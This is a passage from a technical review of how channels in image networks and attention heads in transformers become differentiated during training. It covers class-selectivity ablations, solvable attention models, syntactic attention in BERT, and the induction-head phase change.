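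Recent work helps explain why a selective channel may be dispensable. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied three types of network trained on CIFAR-100, measuring separately how much a channel's response reveals about the task and how much it overlaps with other channels in its layer. Measures of a channel's input signal and overlap predicted whether it could be removed more reliably than measures of task information did. The size of a channel's weights may matter more than either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that when the top tenth of neurons by weight were ablated, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about chance level on CIFAR-10 even after 20 epochs of retraining. Morcos and colleagues had found that selective channels don't tend to have large weights.

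### Selectivity seems to matter more at the start

Ranadive and colleagues repeated the ablations at different epochs. They removed more and more channels from one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared how quickly accuracy fell from its level at that epoch. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later, but the trend was less clear in module 5. The damage from random removal hardly changed over training.

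In modules 4 to 6, selective channels were more important early in training than later, but at every epoch, removing them was less harmful than removing random channels. In module 7, removing selective channels was more harmful than removing random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, and that the deep layers use crude class information from the shallow layers as a shortcut. In six networks, they found that CKA between module 4 and the deepest layers was high during the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. This fits their explanation but isn't direct evidence of linearity. It also doesn't measure individual channels, because CKA compares whole layers.

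Their main experiment applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty with $\alpha = -20$ to modules 4 to 6 only, with five networks per condition. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 prevented the early peak and significantly reduced both training and validation accuracy. Starting it at epoch 5 left accuracy almost as good as without it, and in further runs a one-epoch delay was enough to avoid the harm. The researchers report the accuracy differences as curves rather than percentages. The effect also depended on the penalty's strength. At $\alpha = -1$ the starting time hardly mattered, at $-5$ an early start was worse than a later one, and at $-10$ and $-20$ it was much worse.

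This is good evidence that the first epoch is special, but weaker evidence that selectivity is the reason. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of an untrained network with 1,000 classes (6.9). Any disturbance that large might hurt a network that has learned nothing yet. Encouraging selectivity during the first four epochs also reduced accuracy, and both interventions made the network predict a few classes too often. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help distinguish the two explanations.

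A network trained with the penalty for only the first four epochs recovered by about epoch 20, but one that kept the penalty had still not recovered after 60 epochs.

### What other measurements show

Several studies have tracked which features channels detect, rather than how strongly they prefer one class. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compares the image regions where a channel responds strongly with regions that people have labeled as objects, textures and other concepts. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, although one channel already detected snowy mountains by step 2,446.

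Two other channels in that network detected roads at first, but one later became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. The theory predicts this kind of separation, but this example comes from a set of only six channels chosen as illustrations. The two channels may also have differed from the start in ways that the shared label "road" doesn't capture.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) saw something similar across a whole layer in *Concept-Monitor*. They trained ResNet-18 on scenes and placed each channel on a map according to the words that best described what it detected. After one epoch, the channels in the last module were clustered near "texture". By epoch 10 they had spread out, and they mostly kept their positions for the remaining 30 epochs.

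This looks like a symmetric phase followed by differentiation, but the clump may partly come from the method. A channel's position is an average over all the concept words, weighted by how well each word matches the channel. With Khan and colleagues' settings, a word that scores 0.02 higher in similarity than a thousand equally poor alternatives gets 7.4 times the weight of each, but still less than 1% of the total weight. Channels that match nothing well would therefore all land near the same average, even if they responded to different things. The AlexNet study, by contrast, found no evidence that channels become texture detectors before they become object detectors.

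Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, compared channels by the images that activate them most, which avoids the need for a list of words. They measured how diverse the channels were in VGG16, another image classifier, during training on ImageNet:

| Epoch | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.90 |
| 21 | 2.06 |
| 207 | 2.09 |

About 80% of the increase came by epoch 5, when training accuracy was only around 25%. Channels therefore became different from one another well before the network had finished learning. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether they did so gradually or in one abrupt split.

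Some of the channels' roles probably keep changing much later. Safaai and colleagues ranked the channels of ResNet-18 by how informative each was about the network's margin of confidence in the correct class. The ranking at epoch 50 had a correlation of only 0.27 with the final ranking. When they ranked the channels by the strength of their input signals, the correlation was 0.60. Part of the difference could come from the margin itself, which also changes during training.

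### Is this specialization in the theory's sense?

The rise in class selectivity does not by itself show that channels have specialized, or even that they have differentiated. The index compares one channel's responses to different classes, but specialization also requires different channels to respond to different things. For example, two channels that each respond with 3 to dogs and 1 to trucks have a mean index of 0.5, and the mean is the same if one of them responds with 1 to dogs and 3 to trucks instead.

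This ambiguity can arise in trained networks, because many channels prefer the same class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues found 15 channels that detected dogs, 11 that detected cars and 10 that detected cats, all in the last module.

The early peak in ResNet-50 could even be a symmetric phase. If a network learns some classes sooner than others, all its channels might first respond to the same easy classes. Each channel would then have a high index, but the channels would still be alike. The averages that Ranadive and colleagues report don't show whether this happens. An average can also hide groups of channels that change in opposite directions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared vision models of different sizes and found such a divergence. In larger models, units with counterparts in other models were more likely to respond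 to a single concept, while the remaining units were less likely to.

The later fall in selectivity is equally ambiguous, because classes are probably the wrong components for the shallow and middle layers. Each block in module 4 has 256 output channels, too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own. These channels are more likely to detect edges, textures and parts that many classes share. If a channel changed from favoring one class to detecting fur, its selectivity index would fall even though its role had become clearer.

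*IRIS* (2026) tracked how strongly hidden units in a large vision transformer preferred lines at a particular angle. This selectivity matured very early in training in the earlier layers, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. In ResNet-50, the shallow layers lost class selectivity and the deepest kept it. Although the two networks are very different, these results suggest that whether a layer seems to gain or lose selectivity depends on which kind is measured.

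The timing doesn't match the specialization signature either, because the index rises during the first epoch with no measured plateau before it. However, the checkpoints may be too far apart to reveal a plateau. The classic formula gives an escape time of about 220,000 examples, or 1,700 batches of 128, for a student with 576 inputs and a learning rate of 0.1. ResNet-50 differs from that student in almost every way, so this estimate shows only that an entire symmetric phase could fit between the start of training and the second saved checkpoint.

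If closer monitoring of the loss did reveal a plateau, something other than symmetry between channels might be the cause. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* analyzes a student with only one channel, which still gets stuck near a saddle point if its filter is wider than the teacher's. The symmetry in that case is between the filter and its mirror image.

A better test would compare all the class averages for every channel, at many checkpoints within the first few thousand batches. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) used a similar table for image-segmentation models. These models have learned vectors, called queries, that each propose a region of the image. In small experiments with two, three or four queries, each query's score for one class rose during training while its scores for the others decayed, as Prediction 3 describes. But these models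 match queries to objects during training, which reinforces any early difference between the queries. An ordinary convolutional classifier has no matching step, so its channels might not separate in the same way.

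## What does the theory predict for attention heads?

The closest attention counterpart to the classic theory predicts that heads first learn the signal that all the inputs share. They then separate in stages, starting with the strongest remaining signal. Other solvable models also have stages, but not all of them begin with this shared stage, and their predictions differ for heads that the task doesn't need.

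### One informative token among noise

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová present the model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the attention layer has to output that token. The task builds on *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024). That paper also includes a version with several heads, meant to get each head to align with one direction.

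The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions, $\mathbf{k}^*_1$ to $\mathbf{k}^*_F$. These are fixed random vectors of length about one, and they are nearly perpendicular when $D$ is large. The informative token is

$$\mathbf{x}_\epsilon = \theta_1\mathbf{k}^*_1 + \dots + \theta_F\mathbf{k}^*_F + \text{noise}$$

The directions never change, but the strengths $\theta$ can differ from one sequence to the next.

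Each head $h$ has a single trainable vector $\mathbf{k}_h$. The head's score for a token is the dot product of $\mathbf{k}_h$ with that token, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{h\ell}$. The head outputs the weighted mixture of tokens, and the layer averages the outputs of its $H$ heads. When $D$ is large, different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so the loss depends only on where the heads attend:

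$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\delta_{\ell\epsilon} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} a_{h\ell}\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\delta_{\ell\epsilon}$ is 1 for the informative token and 0 for the others. A layer that always attends to the informative token has zero loss, and one that spreads its attention equally over ten tokens has a loss of 0.9.

Two sets of overlaps describe the state of the layer:

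$$m_{hf} = \mathbf{k}_h\cdot\mathbf{k}^*_f \qquad\qquad q_{hh'} = \mathbf{k}_h\cdot\mathbf{k}_{h'}$$

They are the counterparts of $R$ and $Q$. As in the classic theory, they determine both the loss and their own rates of change when $D$ is large.

### Two heads and a signal that flips

The main example has two heads, two hidden directions and ten tokens, with $D = 10{,}000$. The strength $\theta_1$ is always 1.41, while $\theta_2$ is 1.41 or −1.41 with equal probability.

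At the start, all the overlaps are around 0.01. Increasing a head's overlap with $\mathbf{k}^*_1$ raises the informative token's score in every sequence. Increasing its overlap with $\mathbf{k}^*_2$ raises the score in half the sequences and lowers it in the other half, so at first the effects cancel. Training therefore pushes both heads equally toward $\mathbf{k}^*_1$, the average signal. They begin to align with it at about time 1, where time is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 10,000 sequences, that is 50 steps. Sagitova and colleagues prove that this time doesn't grow with $D$.

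The heads separate only at about time 10, after 500 steps or five million sequences, when one head's overlap with $\mathbf{k}^*_2$ becomes positive and the other's becomes negative. This helps because, with softmax, as long as a token gets less than half of a head's attention, raising its score adds more attention than lowering it by the same amount removes. Suppose all ten tokens have a score of zero, so each gets 10% of the attention. If one head raises the informative token's score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, the token gets 23% of the first head's attention and 4% of the second's, an average of 13.6%.

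The two heads could also lean the same way, but then both would pick up the same noise from the other tokens. In this example, the formula for small overlaps implies that opposite leans grow four times as fast as matching ones. The growth is exponential, as in the escape from the classic plateau, so the wait is on the order of $\log D$. The proof for this phase assumes a weak average signal and small starting weights, but simulations show the same sequence without those restrictions.

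This example resembles the two-unit student. Only two signals occur, one proportional to $\mathbf{k}^*_1 + \mathbf{k}^*_2$ and the other to $\mathbf{k}^*_1 - \mathbf{k}^*_2$. They are perpendicular, and $\mathbf{k}^*_1$ lies halfway between them. On the plateau, both heads point halfway between the two signals, just as both student vectors pointed halfway between the teacher units. Each head then turns toward one signal.

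The run fits the specialization signature if we treat the two signals as the components of the task. If we treat the hidden directions as the components instead, Prediction 3 fails, because neither head loses overlap with $\mathbf{k}^*_1$ as it gains overlap with $\mathbf{k}^*_2$. Real heads might likewise specialize in combinations of the grammatical relations that a researcher lists.

### The strongest signals come first

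The shared phase depends on the signal having a nonzero average. If the average is zero, the heads have nothing to learn together, and their overlaps stay near zero until they start to separate.

In another example, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variances 8 and 2. The early growth rate is proportional to the variance, so overlaps with the first direction grow about four times as fast. (If the variances are equal, the heads learn both directions at the same time.) Ideally, four heads would separate like this, where the signs are those of their overlaps with the two directions:

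| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After the first split | +, 0 | +, 0 | −, 0 | −, 0 |
| After the second split | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − |

Heads A and B have the same role for a while and then take on different ones. Midway through training, a layer can therefore contain both distinct heads and duplicates, so the layer does not specialize at a single moment. With three directions and eight heads, the heads eventually cover all eight combinations of signs.

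Random starting weights can make a split uneven, such as five heads on one side and three on the other. In some runs, a misplaced head later switches sides and evens out the split, so the model doesn't predict that a head always keeps its first role.

The mixtures arise because standard softmax normalizes each head's attention separately. Sagitova and colleagues also tried Bayes-softmax, which normalizes over all the heads together. With this change, heads tended to align with single directions instead. Permutation symmetry makes it likely that heads will separate at some point, but it doesn't determine what each will contain afterwards.

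### Spare heads add noise

A softmax head must always attend to something, because its attention weights add up to one. If the current signal doesn't suit the head, it still produces a mixture of irrelevant tokens, which the layer averages into its output.

Suppose there are five tokens and two strongly aligned heads that point in opposite directions. Whichever sign the signal has, one head attends to the informative token and the other does not. The average attention on that token is then about one half, and the loss is at least 0.31. Equal attention to all five tokens would give a loss of 0.8, so splitting the heads this way helps a lot. But Sagitova and colleagues prove that no set of softmax heads can bring the loss to zero if signals occur with both signs.

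Bayes-softmax avoids this problem because a head with low scores contributes little to the total. Softmax-1 also avoids it, by adding a constant to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than one. Giving each softmax head its own trainable output weight doesn't solve the problem, because that weight can't change from sequence to sequence.

In this model, a layer can still have many redundant heads after training, even when heads specialize. In a pruning experiment with eight heads and four hidden directions, the researchers could remove about four heads with little loss in performance, as long as they rescaled the output. Removing more did greater damage with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax than with standard softmax, which suggests that heads had specialized more with those two functions.

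### The test with handwritten digits

The researchers also replaced the artificial signal with MNIST digits. Each sequence had five patches of 784 pixels, one containing a faint digit under noise and four containing only noise. After training, each of the ten softmax heads had a vector that mixed several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digit patterns. The softmax heads also separated along different digits at different times.

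This supports the prediction that heads separate in stages, and shows that the separation doesn't require Gaussian signals. But the researchers subtracted the average image from every digit, which removed the signal that would have driven the heads' collective phase, so the experiment doesn't test whether heads begin by learning the same thing. It also used the same simplified attention layer, so it provides no evidence about more realistic architectures.

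### Heads that wait their turn

Models of in-context linear regression give a different picture of early training. Each sequence contains example inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with their outputs $y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, followed by a new input. The rule $\mathbf{w}$ changes with every sequence, so the network must predict the new output from the examples in the same sequence.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied heads without softmax. Each head had one key vector, one query vector and a value weight that scaled its output. The inputs varied along four perpendicular directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Starting from small weights, the loss fell in four abrupt drops. At each drop, one more head aligned with one more direction, in order of variance. Their formulas give these values for sequences with 31 examples:

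| Latest direction learned | Loss on the plateau that follows | Time to learn the direction, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | |
| variance 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |
| variance 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| variance 0.2 | 0.21 | 4 |
| variance 0.1 | 0.14 (final) | 16 |

Heads that haven't yet learned a direction stay near zero because a small head grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. A head that starts slightly larger therefore gets far ahead. Suppose one head starts at 0.020 and another at 0.018. By the time the first reaches 1, the second is only at about 0.15. The first head has then learned the direction, and little is left to make the second grow along it.

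On the plateau at 0.64, the layer performs about as well as a single head could, so its loss matches Prediction 1. But one head has done the learning, and the others have hardly begun. Comparing error curves for different numbers of heads, as Goldt and colleagues did for hidden units, couldn't distinguish this from a symmetric phase, but ablation could. If one head accounts for all the improvement, removing it brings the loss back to 1, and removing any other head changes almost nothing. In a symmetric phase, removing any one head would have about the same effect as removing any other.

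The number of drops in the loss depends on details that have little to do with the task. If each head has a single matrix instead of separate keys and queries, as in many theoretical studies, the loss drops only once. Heads with several key and query vectors can learn several directions each. With eight directions to learn, Zhang and colleagues found eight clear plateaus for heads with one key-query pair, but only two for heads with four pairs. They also saw single and multiple drops in the corresponding softmax models, and found that larger starting weights shortened the plateaus. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), training with an idealized version of the Muon optimizer makes all the heads in this model learn at the same time.

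### Tasks shared out or shared

Softmax heads can also divide up separate regression tasks. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analyzed a layer trained to solve several tasks at once. During a warm-up phase, the loss falls slowly while each head gradually begins to specialize in one task. Each head then quickly specializes fully as the loss drops, and finally the weights converge.

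This matches Predictions 3 and 4 well. The match with the symmetric phase is weaker because the proof requires specially arranged starting weights, which already determine the best head for each task. The model shows how a small initial preference can grow into a clear division of labor, but not how randomly initialized heads would acquire those preferences.

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained attention heads from random weights on a single task. The heads formed a positive and a negative group early in training and kept that arrangement. Positive heads attend more to examples that resemble the new input, and negative heads attend more to examples that point the opposite way. The layer in effect subtracts one group's output from the other's, which approximates one step of gradient descent on the examples. All the heads' attention weights had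 nearly the same magnitude, so heads within a group remained close to duplicates.

These heads differ in a useful way, but the task has no separate parts for them to divide up. He et al. also trained layers on several tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, single heads handled more than one task.

Sagitova and colleagues conclude that redundant heads become harmless in the regression models in the appropriate limit, but keep adding noise in their own single-location model. In the regression model with linear attention, a spare head has a value weight near zero and outputs almost nothing. In the single-task softmax model, extra heads share the work. The theory as a whole therefore makes no firm prediction about whether redundancy should fall during training.

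### A sudden change with only one head

An attention pattern can also appear abruptly when there are no other heads to separate from. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer with a single head that has to copy the previous token, which is the first step in the circuit behind an induction head. Two order parameters describe the head, one for attending equally to all tokens and one for attending to the previous token.

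The theory predicts which attention pattern best balances fitting the training data against keeping the weights small, as the number of training sequences grows. For softmax attention, the two competing solutions are equal attention and copying. Equal attention is better when data are scarce. At around 300 sequences in the main example, copying becomes better, and the head's attention pattern and the loss both jump. Networks trained with Adam closely matched this prediction. Without softmax, the head first learned to attend equally to all tokens and then shifted gradually toward copying.

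The horizontal axis here is the amount of data, not training time, so the result doesn't directly predict a jump during a single run. (*Attention Head Specialization* takes a similar approach to the single-location model.) Still, the result weakens one possible argument for the specialization signature. If a head in a language model suddenly acquires a new pattern as the loss drops, that fits Prediction 4, but broken symmetry between heads need not be the cause. Showing that it was would also require evidence of the earlier stage, in which several heads had similar, clearly nonzero overlaps with the target.

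### What the models leave out

The single-location model has one layer, but an induction head depends on an earlier layer to supply information about previous tokens. In a model with several layers, the signals available to a head also change as other layers learn. A plateau could therefore end because an earlier layer has started to provide a useful signal, rather than because a small difference between heads has grown large enough.

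The model's query is fixed, so a head gives a token the same score whichever token the head is updating. This is reasonable for some image models, in which a learned query stands for an object to detect. But a fixed query rules out most of the head functions that researchers look for in language models. A head that links verbs to their objects has to attend to different words depending on the verb, and an induction head has to search for earlier copies of the current token.

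The heads also copy tokens unchanged, because the value matrix is the identity, so they can differ only in where they attend. Trainable value matrices might filter out some of the noise from spare heads as well, if informative and irrelevant tokens lie in different subspaces. The prediction that redundant heads do harm is therefore less likely to carry over to real transformers than the prediction that heads learn strong signals before weak ones. The latter also holds in the linear regression model, where each head has its own value weight.

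## Do attention heads specialize at the moment the loss drops?

In the two best-studied cases, attention heads with recognizable functions appear at about the time the loss drops. This supports Prediction 4 but doesn't show that the heads were alike beforehand. For induction heads, there is good evidence that the delay before the drop has a different cause. The circuit needs heads in two layers, and neither layer gains much until the other has learned its part.

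### Grammar in BERT

Clark and colleagues found heads in the finished BERT model that link verbs to their objects and nouns to their determiners. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later investigated when such heads appear. They use the term "syntactic attention structure" for the tendency of particular heads to focus on particular grammatical relations. They trained BERT from three different random starts and analyzed the first 300,000 steps.

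They measured this structure with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). In a grammatical analysis of a sentence, nearly every word has a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. The UAS is the share of words whose parent the attention heads identify correctly:

1. For each head and each word, the head's guess is the other word with the largest attention weight to or from that word.
2. For each grammatical relation, the researchers pick the head that guesses the parent correctly most often.
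3. They use that head's guesses for that relation, then pool the results over all relations.

Suppose a text has 300 determiners and 100 objects. Head A finds the parents of 10% of the determiners and 80% of the objects, and head B finds 90% and 20%. The UAS uses B for determiners and A for objects, which gives (270 + 80)/400, or 87.5%. Head B alone would score 72.5%.

In every run, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. At the start of this drop, the UAS rose sharply and then leveled off, which Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. The model's grammar improved later, as the loss kept falling, and they call this the capabilities onset. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.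 Each onset is defined as the point where the relevant curve, UAS or BLiMP accuracy, bends upward most sharply.

Five public BERT runs by other researchers fit this account. Their UAS jumped and leveled off within 20,000 steps, although the checkpoints were too far apart to date the jump exactly.

The BERT result matches Prediction 4 well, but the UAS is a poor test of Prediction 3, that each head's overlap with one component rises while its other overlaps fall. The UAS uses only the best head for each relation, so it can rise without any head's overlaps falling. A single head that found every parent would give a perfect UAS. A better test would compare the UAS with the score of the best single head at each checkpoint. The gap between them is 15 points in the example above, but it would be close to zero if all the heads had the same overlaps. A gap that opened suddenly as the loss fell would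 be much stronger evidence of a split.

Grammar may also account for only part of the loss drop. At the structure onset, BERT suddenly got better at predicting masked words from both short and long stretches of text.

### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the UAS and either the loss or the BLiMP score. To test whether the structure matters during training, they added a term to the loss. For each pair of grammatically linked words, the term takes the largest attention weight that any head puts on the link, in each direction, and multiplies it by a constant. A positive constant suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. These are the averages over three runs after 100,000 steps:

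| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | BLiMP (grammar) | GLUE (other language tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, and the model's grammar was worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. The table supports a weaker claim, since the suppressed models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. Promoting syntactic attention hadn't improved grammar by step 100,000, and it made the loss much worse. So attention that aligns more strongly with a labeled relation isn't always more useful to the network.

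The penalty may also have suppressed attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often close together. Attention in the suppressed models did depend less on the distance between words. The evidence that syntax heads matter in finished models is also mixed. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that interventions on syntax heads affected grammatical predictions more than interventions on random heads, but on only one of two measures.

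The suppressed models had their own sharp loss drop around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues present evidence that these models were learning to use more distant context. A sudden drop can therefore occur without syntactic heads.

After brief suppression, the UAS jumped earlier and by a larger amount. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the classic theory, which attributes the delay before the jump to the time small differences between heads take to grow. Pushing all heads away from grammar should, if anything, lengthen that delay. Chen and colleagues suggest that under suppression the network learns other associations faster, and that these provide better features for syntactic attention. If so, the jump depended on other parts of the network developing first. Suppression that lasted beyond the early drop had the opposite effect, and when it lasted long enough, the UAS did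 not jump at all.

### The induction-head phase change

If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, then at the next "Mrs" an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and makes it a more likely continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracked how these heads formed in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

They gave each head a prefix-matching score. The model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the score is the average attention weight the head puts on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. To do this, they compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th.

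In models with more than one layer, both measures changed abruptly in the same window, from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (1–2% of the way through training for the large models). The loss advantage of the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss here, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) The overall loss curve also had a visible bump, where it fell faster than just before or after.

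One-layer models had no bump and formed no induction heads, because the circuit needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current one.

To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues built models in which each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, so that a single layer could form induction heads. With this modification, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. They also removed individual heads from small models and found that, in those made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

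In small models, the loss matched that of a one-layer model until the bump. Similarly, the errors of Goldt and colleagues' image networks at first matched the error of a network with one hidden unit. But the one-layer model here has 12 heads, so matching its loss indicates that the layers weren't yet working together, not that the heads within a layer were duplicates.

The timing evidence is weaker for the large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each, taken at doubling intervals. For models of up to 16 layers, only one snapshot falls inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens, so the order of the changes is unknown. The small models had a snapshot about every 50 million tokens. Their phase change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which partly overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, although the abrupt change doesn't seem to follow the schedule.

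Olsson and colleagues also point out that induction heads and in-context learning could have a common cause. When the loss drops, the model might be learning to combine its layers in general, which would give it many kinds of two-layer circuit at once.

Other studies also find that the change comes early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that three models of roughly a billion active parameters formed induction circuits within about the first 2% of training, although some of the heads involved changed later. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) treats induction heads and syntactic attention structure as signs of the same early transition.

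### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine the timing. If $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each, the number of training steps before induction heads emerge is about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

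They fitted this formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed times, in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. For the Pythia models, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%.

Model size had no significant effect on the wait. This counts against applying Zhou and colleagues' analysis of wide networks directly to induction heads, because that analysis predicts that the wait grows steeply with width. It is weaker evidence against the classic theory, whose logarithmic rule predicts only a small increase that the regression could easily have missed.

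In the classic theory, escape times also vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of nearly 30% for a pair of units with 10,000 inputs. Aoyama and colleagues ran six configurations with three random seeds each, and emergence times typically varied by only 2% to 16%. Three seeds is a small sample, and a model with many heads might vary less because its emergence time depends on the fastest head. Still, nothing in these results suggests that emergence is delayed until a chance difference grows.

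The training data affect induction head formation more than the random seed does. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from real word-pair statistics, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, induction heads formed if the same token followed it again at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. In natural text, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they emerged but didn't significantly change when they emerged.

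### Is the jump an artifact of the metric?

A graph can jump suddenly even when the network changes gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. If accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

This objection applies to both the UAS and BLiMP accuracy. A head's guess becomes right as soon as the correct word gets slightly more attention than any other word, and a BLiMP answer becomes right as soon as the model gives the correct sentence a slightly higher probability than the incorrect one. Chen and colleagues replaced the UAS with the attention weight on the correct words, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence, and still found both jumps.

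They also considered whether the network had started taking larger steps. The learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the drop. The jumps remained when they plotted the results against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, or the total distance the weights had traveled.

For induction heads, the main measures are already continuous. The prefix-matching score is an average attention weight, and in-context learning is a difference between losses. Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures in one model and found that all four changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy improved slightly later than the rank of the correct token. This is the threshold effect the objection describes, since a token that moves from 50,257th place to second adds nothing to accuracy. But the effect only slightly delayed the jump and didn't create it.

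Continuous metrics don't settle everything, because attention weights themselves respond unevenly to changes in the scores beneath them. With 100 tokens to choose from, a steadily rising score for one token gives these weights:

| Score advantage over the other tokens | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |

A head's parameters could therefore be changing steadily while its attention pattern appears quite quickly. The jump is still real, since the network's output depends on the attention weights and the loss does drop. But a pattern's abrupt appearance is only weak evidence that the heads split abruptly.

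### A controlled study of induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the phase change in a model small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the third image's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look them up within each one.

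The model soon reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it chose between the two labels it had just seen; guessing among all five possible labels would give 20%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues measured each head's induction strength, its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. A head that puts 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the other has a strength of 0.4. Induction strength rose in the second layer as the loss fell. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest, but all eight heads showed some of the same behavior.

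They also measured how much each layer contributed directly to the output at each checkpoint. Before the drop, the first layer's direct contribution reduced the loss. By the end it had almost no effect, and the second layer's direct contribution reduced the loss instead.

After training, the induction heads were largely redundant:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
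| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| Only Head 3 | about 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |
| Only Head 5 | 65% |

Removing any single head other than Head 3 made almost no difference, but the weaker heads' contributions added up, and together they could replace the strongest head. The three previous-token heads in the first layer were also partly interchangeable. Each supported at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some supported several, so the heads didn't form fixed pairs.

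Several heads acquire the same function as the loss drops, which differs from the split that the theory predicts. Singh and colleagues considered whether the later heads specialize in correcting Head 3's mistakes, but the evidence was mixed. Some later heads were better at copying the labels that Head 3 copied least reliably. But on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, Head 5 was right only 56% of the time, compared with 65% overall, probably because those sequences were harder.

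### Why two layers can cause a delay

Singh and colleagues trained with all but one second-layer head switched off from the start, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task nearly perfectly, and the loss in every run still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, though somewhat later than with all eight. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a split between induction heads causes the drop, because a single head has no others in its layer to split from.

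To find out what delayed the head's formation, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They supplied the correct result of one part of the circuit throughout training and let the network learn the rest. The circuit has three main parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output.

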